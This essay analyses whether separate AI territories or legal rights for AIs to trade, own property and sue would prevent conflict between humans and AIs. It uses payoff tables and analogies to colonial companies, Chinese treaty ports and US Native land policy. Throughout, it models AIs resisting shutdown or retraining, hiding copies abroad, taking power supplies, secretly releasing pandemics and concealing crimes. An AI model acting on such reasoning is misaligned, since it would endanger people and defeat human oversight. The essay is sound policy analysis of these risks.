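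Humans might therefore ban backups outside the territory. If the ban worked, a single surprise attack could reach every AI citizen. That would give the AIs a strong reason to attack first or to hide copies abroad. If the ban didn't work, the territory would be a poor hostage. Price lists have the same weakness, because they also assume that AIs care about particular computers.

An AI state would also depend on humans to survive physically, at least at first. Its chips, generators, cooling equipment and spare parts would all come from human suppliers and have to reach Antarctica by ship or aircraft. Humans could stop the shipments without using force. That might keep the AIs peaceful for a time, but it would also give them a reason to build their own factories. Once they had done so, power would shift again, because humans would have lost their main leverage.

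### The Antarctic Treaty

Antarctica already has a legal system. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), the official text in the UK Treaty Series, bars states from making new territorial claims there and freezes existing ones. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It also bans the disposal of radioactive waste on the continent, which would complicate using nuclear power for data centres. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that a later environmental protocol prohibits all activities related to mineral resources, so an AI state could not mine its own metals there.

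Some of these rules would suit an AI territory well. Observers from the governing states may enter every station at any time and may also inspect from the air. Humans could learn a great deal about the AIs' strength from such inspections, and the ban on military bases would make a surprise attack from the territory harder. But the governments that accept these terms keep their armies and most of their wealth on other continents. AIs that had moved everything they owned to Antarctica would be opening all of it to observers from their most likely enemies.

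Changing the Antarctic Treaty would require agreement from every state with a vote. The treaty has 58 parties, but only the 29 Consultative Parties take part in decisions, and each can block a proposal (Ferrada, 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*). Belarus, Canada and Türkiye applied to become Consultative Parties at a meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, and none succeeded. Canada had been trying since 2021. Since these governments couldn't agree to give another state a vote, they are unlikely to agree to give Antarctica to AIs.

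A government that wanted to host an AI territory could get around a veto by legally leaving the treaty, but this would be slow. Any Consultative Party may now request a conference of all the parties to review the treaty. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority vote if that majority includes most of the Consultative Parties. The amendment takes effect only if all the Consultative Parties ratify it. If they haven't done so within two years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Leaving would not oblige other states to accept that the government had a right to the land.

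### Would it count as a state?

The usual legal test for a state comes from the International Conference of American States' *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). It lists four criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the ability to deal with other states. The textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* notes that few states are parties to the convention but still treats the criteria as a useful starting point.

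An AI state could have a defined territory if some government gave it one, and it could probably organise a government. Its claim to statehood is weakest on population. The textbook describes states as collectivities of human beings, and the convention's drafters had no reason to consider anything else. Even if lawyers accepted AIs as a population, it would be hard to call that population permanent when it could double overnight, merge into a single system or move to another continent within hours.

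A state's capacity to deal with other states depends partly on politics. The convention declares that a state exists whether or not others recognise it, and that no state may intervene in another's affairs. Those are the protections an AI state would want most, but in practice it would need human governments to honour them, and to let it buy chips, sign treaties and open bank accounts. The convention also bars its parties from recognising territory taken by force, so an AI state would have a stronger legal claim to land that humans granted voluntarily than to land AIs had won in a civil war.

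The best-known attempt to apply these criteria to an AI project was fictional. In 2023 Del Complex announced a barge with 10,000 Nvidia chips that would train AI models in international waters, out of reach of new US rules. The company called the barge a "sovereign nation state" with its own security forces. The announcement received more than 2 million views, and some news sites reported it as fact. VICE's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that neither the company nor the barge was real. Del Complex described itself as an "alternate reality corporation" and sold digital collectibles and clothing.

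Pereira reports in *The First $500M, 10,0000 GPU, AI Sovereign Territory* that Del Complex claimed each barge would satisfy the Montevideo criteria. Its charter would establish a government, and its staff and security forces would be the permanent population. So even in the fictional version, the citizens were human. The AI models on board were equipment, and the barge was meant to free a company from regulation.

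### Could AIs live in orbit?

Remote sites would answer some of these objections, and orbit is the most remote option that companies are now pursuing. Digital Journal reports that the US government authorised SpaceX in late November to launch up to 1 million data-center satellites (*U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for use in space, according to Jewett (*Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). SpaceX will use the new version in its Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

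Humans could disable computers in orbit without killing people living nearby, because the computers would not be in a city. In that respect, orbit would be a better territory for AIs than any on the ground.

A territory in orbit would not be independent, however. SpaceX needed a government's permission to launch, and a human company makes the chips. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim sovereignty in space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so AIs on an American satellite would still be under American law. The boundary would be less clear than a coastline because human communication and weather satellites share the same region of space. A fight there could scatter debris that damaged both sides' equipment. The data centres would also need a connection to the ground to be useful, and AIs could copy themselves back down through it.

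### Tegmark's zones

Goldstein's proposal starts with humans in control of the land. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a much later stage, when AIs are far more capable than people and the Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computing facilities, with no biological life. In mixed zones, humans live among robots, computers and people who have merged with machines. Human-only zones ban enhanced humans and machines with human-level intelligence or above.

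Many competing superintelligent AIs own most of the machine zones, and their only common rule is to protect private property, including human property. Human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on that nobody there could sell property to non-humans. In the mixed zones, most landowners have sold a small part of their land to AIs in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants.

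*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this future as peaceful coexistence thanks to property rights. Tegmark is much more doubtful in the book. He asks why the balance of power between several superintelligent AIs should last for thousands of years, when they might merge or the smartest might take over. He also sees no clear reason for machines to respect human property once they can do all human work better and more cheaply.

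The bargaining model makes this concern more precise. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the total. Any peaceful deal would then leave them with about 1% to 2% of everything. A border might mark that share clearly, but it could not enlarge it. As the AIs became stronger and stood to lose less from war, both ends of that range would approach zero. Goldstein excludes this situation by assuming that the two sides have comparable power.

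The zones could also disappear without a war. Tegmark expects that AIs could persuade people to sell them much of the remaining human land. Even people who distrusted machines might sell a plot to save a sick child, and AIs could encourage voters in the human-only zones to campaign for the right to sell.

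## Would trade under shared law keep the peace better?

The main alternative to separation is integration, in which AIs with goals of their own could make contracts, own property and sue under human law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that these rights would make war less likely. An AI that could earn what it wanted by trading would lose those earnings if it went to war, and its human customers could no longer buy from it. These rights go further than Delaware's draft, under which the human-controlled owner of an AI-run company keeps the profits.

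Like Goldstein's theory of war, the argument covers AIs of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably control but which could still lose a fight.

### The game under present law

An AI is currently the property of the company that developed it. If it pursues a goal of its own, it uses computing time that could be earning the company money, so the company has reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. The company gets all the benefit of a shutdown, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side, including governments.

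Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. In this table and similar later ones, the humans' payoff comes first, as in Goldstein's.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
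|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

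Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on the assumption that a one-sided attack has a very high payoff. If that payoff were below 3,000, peace could be stable without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Laws that punish AIs for violence would not help here. AIs that already expect humans to shut them down have nothing more to lose.

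### A right not to be harmed

The law could instead forbid humans from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but owners could still make it work for them all day. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, and the AIs choose between attacking and obeying.

| | AIs attack | AIs obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans exploit AIs** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
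| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

AIs that expect exploitation now get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get more from exploiting obedient AIs than from leaving them alone, so they exploit them. This peace depends on the exploitation, because the AIs would gain by attacking if humans left them alone.

It is also fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but there would be too little to divide between the two sides. The AIs will obey only if exploitation leaves them more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploitation only if it leaves them more than 3,000, so the total must exceed 4,000.

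The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Whatever it gives them is taken from humans, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger.

### Why many small trades could do better

Trade differs from these rights because both sides can gain from it. If goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, a price of 3 leaves each side with 3. But if no court will enforce the bargain, each does better by cheating, so rational parties won't make it. Salib and Goldstein compare the payoffs with and without an enforceable contract, listing the buyer's first.

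| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer keeps it | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Only the seller keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Neither keeps it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a contract, each side does better by keeping the bargain whatever the other does, because the injured party can sue.

Humans and AIs could sign millions of small contracts to trade with each other. A single contract not to fight might be unenforceable, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. In one small trade, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Property rights would let it keep the computing time, and the right to sue over deliberate harm would stop its customers from threatening to destroy it unless it worked for less. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized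 the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

The two sides can trade repeatedly. If each earns 3 per trade, then after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 an attack is worth.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
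|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The game is now a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, like Goldstein's game of limited and total war, so mutual attack is still a stable outcome. If trade is worth only 5,001, a side should choose it only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. At 2,000 trades, worth 6,000, it needs to be only 50% sure. The case for peace therefore depends on trade being worth much more than an attack, which Salib and Goldstein expect. They also want governments to grant the rights early, while humans can still make AIs work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would be convincing evidence of peaceful intentions.

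The model makes trade look safer than it is, partly because it assumes that an attacker ends with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so only future trades could restrain it. It would gain by attacking once it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades.

The other assumption is that a distant trade is worth as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds are needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of rounds is enough. If every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, even if the law sets no end date.

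### What a wall takes away

A perfectly sealed domain would return humans and AIs to the first game, where they can only attack or ignore each other. Peace would be worth 3,000 and a successful surprise attack 5,000. Separation can keep the peace in that game only by making attacks much harder or less rewarding, which is difficult if AIs can copy themselves out of their domain.

A partial wall has a milder form of the same problem. If a limit on currency exchange blocked nine tenths of the gains from trade, each round would be worth 0.3 instead of 3, and it would take 16,667 rounds of trade to match the value of an attack. The limit would protect outsiders from a crash among the agents, but it would also leave both sides with less to lose from a war.

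### Do trading states fight less?

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflicts. They cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Randomisation makes it fairly clear that the trading caused the change, but the trial measured votes, not violence.

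Evidence about wars comes mostly from statistics on pairs of countries. Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019) quotes a study by Lee and Pyun, who used 243,225 observations of country pairs from 1950 to 2000 and found that pairs that traded more fought less. The effect was stronger for neighbours, which are more likely to fight in the first place. Openness to world trade in general also reduced conflict, though more between distant countries than between neighbours.

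The most serious challenge is that peaceful countries may trade more simply because war interrupts trade. Two earlier studies used one equation for how trade affects conflict and another for how conflict affects trade, and estimated them together. They found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reduce conflict. In *Trade does promote peace* (2010), Hegre, Oneal and Russett argue that one of these studies did not adequately control for countries' size or power, and they report that trade's peaceful effect reappears once they correct the models. Lee and Pyun also allowed for effects in both directions and still found that trade promotes peace.

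Two of the three researchers, Russett and Oneal, had already defended the link between trade and peace against critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), using data from 1950 to 1992. The link is probably real, but it seems to depend on how researchers model it. Trade also doesn't guarantee peace, since it was growing in the decades before the First World War.

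It is harder to say how far the finding applies to AIs. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them, and AIs could trade mostly with one another, so they might lose less by fighting humans. AIs could also copy their workers whenever they needed more, which no state in these data could do.

### A wage that does not buy enough food

Trade can restrain AIs only while humans have something to sell. Humans could sell land and computers at first, but those sales would end once the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on AIs wanting to buy human labour. Salib and Goldstein think it likely that AIs will eventually be more efficient than humans at every task AIs value. They therefore rely on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Their example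 is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers.

Suppose an AI can spend an hour of computing either on research that it values at $60 or on steering robots that service 10 server racks. Each rack it services therefore costs it $6 in lost research. A technician can service two racks in a day or spend the day on other work that pays $4, so each rack costs her $2 in lost earnings. The AI is far better at both jobs, yet both sides gain at any price between $2 and $6 a rack. At $5, she earns $10 a day instead of $4, and the AI saves $1 on every rack.

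If food, housing and energy cost her $15 a day, she cannot live on this wage, even though comparative advantage makes the trade worthwhile. At $6 a rack, the most the AI would pay, she would still earn only $12.

Technical progress could move her wage in either direction.

| Change | Most the AI would pay per rack | Highest daily wage | Covers $15 a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $12 | No |
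| The AI's research becomes twice as valuable | $12 | $24 | Yes |
| The AI becomes twice as good at both jobs | $6 | $12 | No |
| The AI becomes twice as good at servicing racks | $3 | $6 | No |
| The AI can buy any amount of extra computing at $30 an hour | $3 | $6 | No |

Salib and Goldstein emphasise the kind of change in the second row. As AIs get better at what they value most, their time becomes more valuable, so they have more reason to hire people for everything else. The main difficulty is the case in the last row, where an AI can cheaply add computing power and run more copies of itself. An hour of its time is then worth no more than what another hour of computing costs.

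The outcome also depends on which resource is scarce. If AIs are short of chips, humans are useful because they don't need chips to live. If AIs are short of energy, every person they feed and house uses some of it. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and then be short of chips instead. But new chips need electricity and space, so an AI that keeps adding chips will keep needing more of both. If its demand raised the technician's living costs to $30 a day, even a wage of $24 would not cover them.

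People could also work for one another, as Salib and Goldstein point out, or live on rent and dividends. But this income would support them only as long as the AIs respected human property.

### Taking instead of trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that very powerful AIs would respect shared law. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* answers people who think such AIs would leave Earth alone because space has so much more to offer. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a sum so small that he would not miss it, though that gives him no reason to hand it over.

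Humans might offer to pay for the sunlight, but they would have to turn $77 worth of it into something the AI valued more than what it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. The arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses' labour did not, because after cars arrived it was not always worth the price of their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as the inhabitants' labour. Similarly, an AI might get $12 a day from the technician's work but $40 a day from using the land and electricity that support her.

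Salib and Goldstein agree with Yudkowsky that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. They differ from him mainly in emphasis, because they expect AIs to spend a long time below that level. To take everything with so little loss, an AI would have to win before humans could destroy what it wanted. Humans could make this harder with even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time, or with a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. Losing those chips would hurt AIs much more than people, since most everyday computing runs on other hardware.

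They also concede that rights could make matters worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become far stronger, and attack once humans had no chance of winning. They answer that without rights, the war would have come sooner. This is convincing only if the first game describes the situation correctly. If humans and AIs could have left each other alone from the start, the rights would have helped arm the AI without preventing any war.

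### Institutions or shared values

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AIs could have reason to obey property law even if they don't share human values. Humans don't share one another's values either, and he thinks they mostly live in peace because their institutions make cooperation benefit people more than crime does. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it can own property, it can make or buy paperclips openly, whereas stealing would risk deactivation and so the end of its paperclip production. He accepts that the argument fails for an AI that values theft for its own sake, but he expects few AIs to be like that.

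A commenter on Barnett's post answers that the paperclip maker would do even better if it owned property and also secretly started a pandemic whenever it expected to profit. For example, if humans were mismanaging their part of a contract and the AI could expect to double its wealth by killing them, it might accept a 40% chance of getting caught. It could not openly bargain for the same gain, because asking for money not to release a disease is extortion, and other AIs could repeat the demand. The commenter thinks people rarely plan such crimes because nearly all of them badly want to fit in with their society, which may not be true of AIs.

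Barnett is right that strangers with little in common can trade under the same law. Giving AI agents rights would also remove one motive for violence, the fear of shutdown. But courts and police work because almost every offender is weaker than the state, and an AI agent that can make a thousand copies of itself might not be. The pandemic example also shows that agents with rights could still gain from some crimes if detection is poor. Separate domains would not remove the motive to release a disease, though they might make it harder to release.

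### Trade through a controlled boundary

Supporters of shared law also want some barriers. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. They would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and might require them to report how they use their computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a model. An AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. Barnett also thinks controls and rights can work together. Among supporters of separation, Tomašev and colleagues want a sandbox economy with regulated links to the outside.

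A compromise would give AIs an enforceable right to trade across a boundary that humans monitor. Inspectors could check a vaccine design on its way out and stop weapons or laboratory equipment from going in. Restricting what may cross would probably interfere less with peace than tightly capping total trade, since most of the gains from trade would come from harmless goods. But it would protect less against financial accidents, so the boundary might still need limits on credit.

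AIs would also need to trust whoever controlled the boundary. If they believed each trade carried even a 0.1% risk that humans would close it permanently or seize their earnings, attack would look better in the model. An emergency power could therefore stop trade for a few days without taking anyone's property, and an independent court could decide on anything longer. Foreign companies and immigrants rely on human courts in much this way. Salib and Goldstein note that these groups often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the host country would lose the benefits of their trade. The benefits of trading with AIs would likewise give humans a lasting reason to honour AIs' rights. AIs might lose their reason to honour human rights much sooner, because they could stop needing human technicians long before people stopped needing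 vaccines from AIs.

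## What do colonial companies, treaty ports and reserved lands show?

Unequal groups have traded across guarded boundaries before, often under colonial rule. In the Financial Times on 4 June 2026, Milei and his deregulation minister, Sturzenegger, used a colonial company as a precedent for AI policy. They wrote that companies run by AI agents need the legal framework that has supported capitalism for four centuries. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports that they traced this framework to the Dutch East India Company of 1602. They credited the company with introducing limited liability, which they said led to the Industrial Revolution. Milei hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam had been for seaborne trade.

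Harari answered in the same newspaper four days later, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes him at length. People felt the consequences of the Dutch innovation most sharply in Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia. The company captured and burned the port in 1619, built Batavia on the site and governed an Asian empire from there for the benefit of its shareholders. Historians call such a body a company-state. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* quotes Harari's warning that a country that makes AIs legal persons could become "not a company state, but an AI state". He added that prison, which deters human executives, means nothing to an AI, and that an AI manager would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death.

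Milei replied on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). The Dutch company ruled territory, used military force and signed treaties under powers delegated by the Dutch state, so he blamed the state for the abuse. He argued that an AI-run company would have no such powers, and that courts could seize its assets or dissolve it. He also drew the opposite conclusion from the bankruptcy argument. If an AI fears bankruptcy as a person fears death, he argued, it has more to lose than an executive who fears prison and should be more careful to obey the law.

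Milei's and Harari's claims about deterrence apply to companies in different financial positions. An AI manager whose company is rich has a lot to lose from a fine and might well be cautious, but one that expects its company to be bankrupt next month has nothing more to lose by cheating. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can still go to prison after the money has gone. Milei's argument also assumes that the authorities discover the crime, and an AI that fears dissolution has a reason to hide its crimes as well as to avoid them. Harari was attacking companies with no responsible human, while the bill, as The Next Web reported, keeps a human representative and a human promoter.

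Milei's historical argument depends on whether a state can control a company simply because it has the legal power to end it.

### Companies that became governments

The Dutch parliament chartered the Dutch East India Company in March 1602 and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also allowed it to build forts, appoint governors and judges, keep soldiers and make treaties with local rulers. Milei is therefore right about where its powers came from.

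The company used them on the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. It had pressured village leaders into contracts that reserved the whole crop for it. The islanders kept selling to English and Asian traders, who brought them food, and in 1609 some of them killed a Dutch commander who had come to negotiate. In 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded. The company killed, enslaved or drove out about 14,000 of the roughly 15,000 islanders, then divided the nutmeg groves into plots and brought in enslaved workers to farm them. Its directors thought Coen had been too harsh, but later sent him back to Asia for a second term.

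Years of trade between Banda and the company did not keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's case for contracts between humans and AIs depends on a court that either side can use, but on Banda the company was the buyer and also controlled the court and the army. The killings weaken one of Harari's arguments, because every officer involved was human and could in principle have gone to prison. The Irish Times similarly objects that companies already behave like non-human intelligences because they pursue profit whatever the damage. But Banda supports Harari's larger fear that a company with the powers of a state will use them for its shareholders.

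The English East India Company, chartered at the end of 1600, got its most valuable power, the right to tax Bengal, from a foreign ruler its army had beaten, a case that Milei's answer does not cover. The British Crown had allowed the company to have soldiers. They defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and, in 1764, an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. In 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Robert Clive, the company's governor in Bengal, expected revenues of 25 million rupees and a net gain of 12.2 million, then worth about £1.65 million. The company, which had been shipping silver to India to buy cloth, could now pay with Indian taxes. It kept collecting them through the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions.

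The British government soon took a share of the money, £400,000 a year from 1767. When the company ran short of cash in 1772 and asked for help, Parliament began to take control.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, and created a governor-general with a council and provided for a supreme court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | Set up a government board to supervise the company's political and military decisions |
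| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, apart from tea |
| 1833 | Ended its monopoly on trade with China and made it stop trading, but let it go on governing |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |

This took 85 years, although Parliament had the legal power to act much sooner. Some of the company's shareholders sat in Parliament, the government wanted the revenue, and no other British organisation was ready to administer Bengal. A letter from London could take six months to arrive. Milei's answer relies on the power to dissolve a company, but a government may depend too heavily on a company to dissolve it. A state that got a tenth of its taxes from AI-run companies, or relied on them to run its power grid, would face the same difficulty. Expiry dates like the one in Delaware's draft are useful because they force a decision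 while the companies are still small enough to close.

### Foreign courts in Chinese ports

After losing the First Opium War, China opened five ports to British trade under the Treaty of Nanjing of 1842. An agreement the next year let Britain try its own subjects for crimes they committed there, and the United States obtained a fuller version of this right in 1844. Other countries followed, and the system spread to dozens of ports. British traders had distrusted Chinese criminal law since at least 1784, when a salute fired from the ship *Lady Hughes* killed two Chinese boatmen and Chinese officials executed the gunner.

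In most cases, the defendant's nationality decided which court heard a dispute. A Chinese silk dealer who claimed that a British merchant owed him money had to sue before a British consul under British law, while a British merchant with a claim against the dealer went to a Chinese magistrate. Two British merchants could settle a dispute without any Chinese official. The system worked best in these cases because both merchants knew the law, and from 1865 Britain had a Supreme Court in Shanghai with professional judges. Many Chinese business owners moved into Shanghai's foreign-run settlements, where their property was safer during China's civil wars.

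Disputes between Chinese and foreigners caused far more trouble. A foreigner who injured a Chinese person answered to a judge from his own country. Consuls were also supposed to promote their countries' trade, and some smaller countries appointed merchants as consuls. The foreign powers extended their authority over Chinese people too. From 1864 a Mixed Court in Shanghai heard cases against Chinese residents of the International Settlement before a Chinese magistrate, who in many cases sat with a foreign assessor. After the 1911 revolution the foreign consuls took over appointing the court's Chinese judges. On 30 May 1925 the settlement's British-led police fired on a crowd of protesters and killed at least nine people. Strikes and boycotts spread to other Chinese cities.

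The treaties set no date for closing the foreign courts. In 1902 Britain promised to give up its own once it was satisfied with Chinese law, which left the decision to Britain. Germany and Austria-Hungary lost their privileges when China declared war on them in 1917, and the Soviet Union renounced Russia's in 1924. Britain and the United States gave up theirs in January 1943, when they needed China as an ally and Japan had already occupied Shanghai. Japan had accepted foreign courts in 1858 and had ended them by 1899, after writing new legal codes and becoming a military power.

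A special zone for AI agents could copy the part that worked, with a tribunal that might quickly settle contract disputes between agents under rules known to all of them. But if people harmed by an agent also had to sue in that tribunal, the zone would repeat the feature that caused so much resentment in China. The host state could avoid this by keeping outsiders' claims in its ordinary courts and by setting a closing date that the zone's beneficiaries cannot postpone.

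### Lines that moved west

Britain tried a physical boundary in North America. King George III's Proclamation of 1763 closed the land beyond the Appalachians to white settlement and barred private purchases of Native land. The government had just faced an uprising by Native nations around the Great Lakes and wanted to avoid paying for more frontier wars. But it had too few soldiers to keep settlers out, and wealthy colonists expected the ban to end. George Washington, who was looking for western land, privately called it "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians". *Jefferson, the Norman Yoke, and American Indian Lands* (Williams, 1987) describes the sixty years of argument over Native land rights that followed the Proclamation.

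The line moved within five years. In 1768 the Iroquois Confederacy sold Britain land as far as the Ohio River, including hunting grounds of the Shawnee, who had not agreed to the sale. In 1783 Britain ceded its claims as far as the Mississippi to the United States without consulting the nations that lived there.

Doubts about who had the authority to bind each side weakened new agreements. The federal government negotiated treaties to protect Native nations in the south, but according to EBSCO some southern states, notably Georgia, rejected its authority. In 1804, the United States obtained land in western Illinois from a delegation of Sauk and Fox men who had no authority to give it up. The Newberry Library records that tribal leaders repudiated the deal as soon as they heard of it, and the United States enforced it anyway. Authority would be harder to settle in an agreement with AIs, because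 it is unclear who could sign for a thousand copies of a system, or for copies made after the signing.

*Indian Land Cessions*, an entry in a reference encyclopedia, links another change in policy to military defeats that ended the threat from the eastern nations. Thomas Jefferson had hoped to integrate them into American society, but his successors decided to separate them from it. Under the Removal Act of 1830, the government pushed most of the eastern nations across the Mississippi, many of them into what became Indian Territory. About 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokee are thought to have died during their removal.

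The Cherokee treaty of 1835, which only a minority faction signed, promised the nation that no state or territory would ever include its new land without its consent. Congress opened much of the land farther north to settlers in 1854. After the Civil War, the government made the nations in Indian Territory give up the western half of the territory, and in 1889 it let settlers race for nearly two million acres there. Congress then divided most of the land the nations still held in common into private plots. In 1907 the whole territory became part of the state of Oklahoma.

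Some of the legal promises remained in force after the boundary was no longer observed in practice. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the US Supreme Court found that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, so the state could not prosecute Native people for serious crimes there. The ruling restored some jurisdiction to the Creek Nation and federal courts, but it did not return the land to its former owners.

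### When settlers bought land and when they fought

Settlers bought land in some periods and fought for it in others. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain why, using a theory from the economics of lawsuits in which two parties settle out of court when both would do better than at trial. As The American Conservative summarises it, the theory predicts more raids when fighting takes fewer resources and more bargaining when land rights are clearer.

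A simplified example shows why it matters who pays for the fighting. Suppose a piece of land is worth $100 both to settlers and to the Native nation that lives there. Fighting costs each side $15, and negotiating a treaty costs the settlers $12. If the settlers have a 60% chance of winning, they expect to gain $45 from fighting, so after the cost of negotiating they would pay up to $43 for the land. The Native nation expects $25 from fighting, so both sides gain from a sale at any price between $25 and $43. The other rows show what happens when taxpayers cover the settlers' $15.

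| Who fights for the settlers | Chance of winning | Most the settlers would pay | Least the Native nation would accept | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The settlers themselves | 60% | $43 | $25 | Sale |
| An army that taxpayers fund | 60% | $28 | $25 | Sale at a low price |
| A stronger army that taxpayers fund | 90% | Nothing | Almost nothing | Fighting |

In the last row, the settlers expect $90 from fighting. Even if the Native nation gave up the land for free, the settlers would get only $88 after paying to negotiate the treaty. The war still destroys $30, but the settlers bear none of that loss.

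The historical record broadly fits. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports Anderson and McChesney's finding that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. (Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their article, ends the peaceful period at about 1830.) Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871. Anderson and McChesney partly blame the turn to war on the standing army, which shifted the cost of fighting from settlers to taxpayers and created professional soldiers whose careers benefited from war.

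The evidence that a standing army caused the shift from treaties to battles is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it replaced the militias in 1865. If the later date is right, the army cannot explain why battles overtook treaties two decades earlier. The United States had a small regular army long before either date, so any effect must have come from its growth. Over the same period, railways expanded, guns improved and the number of settlers grew.

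Treaties could also lead to war when the weaker side had no way to enforce them. The Independent Institute recounts that the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre, and the U.S. government failed to pay them as agreed. The Sioux had no court where they could effectively sue the government. After a crop failure in 1862 left them desperate for food, they fought for about a month to take the land back. The government hanged 38 of them.

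Economists and legal scholars have since questioned whether "trade" is the right word for the peaceful years. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) found that the US government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for land. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades) accepts that the government seized few acres by direct force but argues that it combined purchase and threats in whatever way cost least. Settlers spread disease and killed the game that Native people hunted, which weakened the sellers before talks began. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from Native nations, so buyers never bid against one another.

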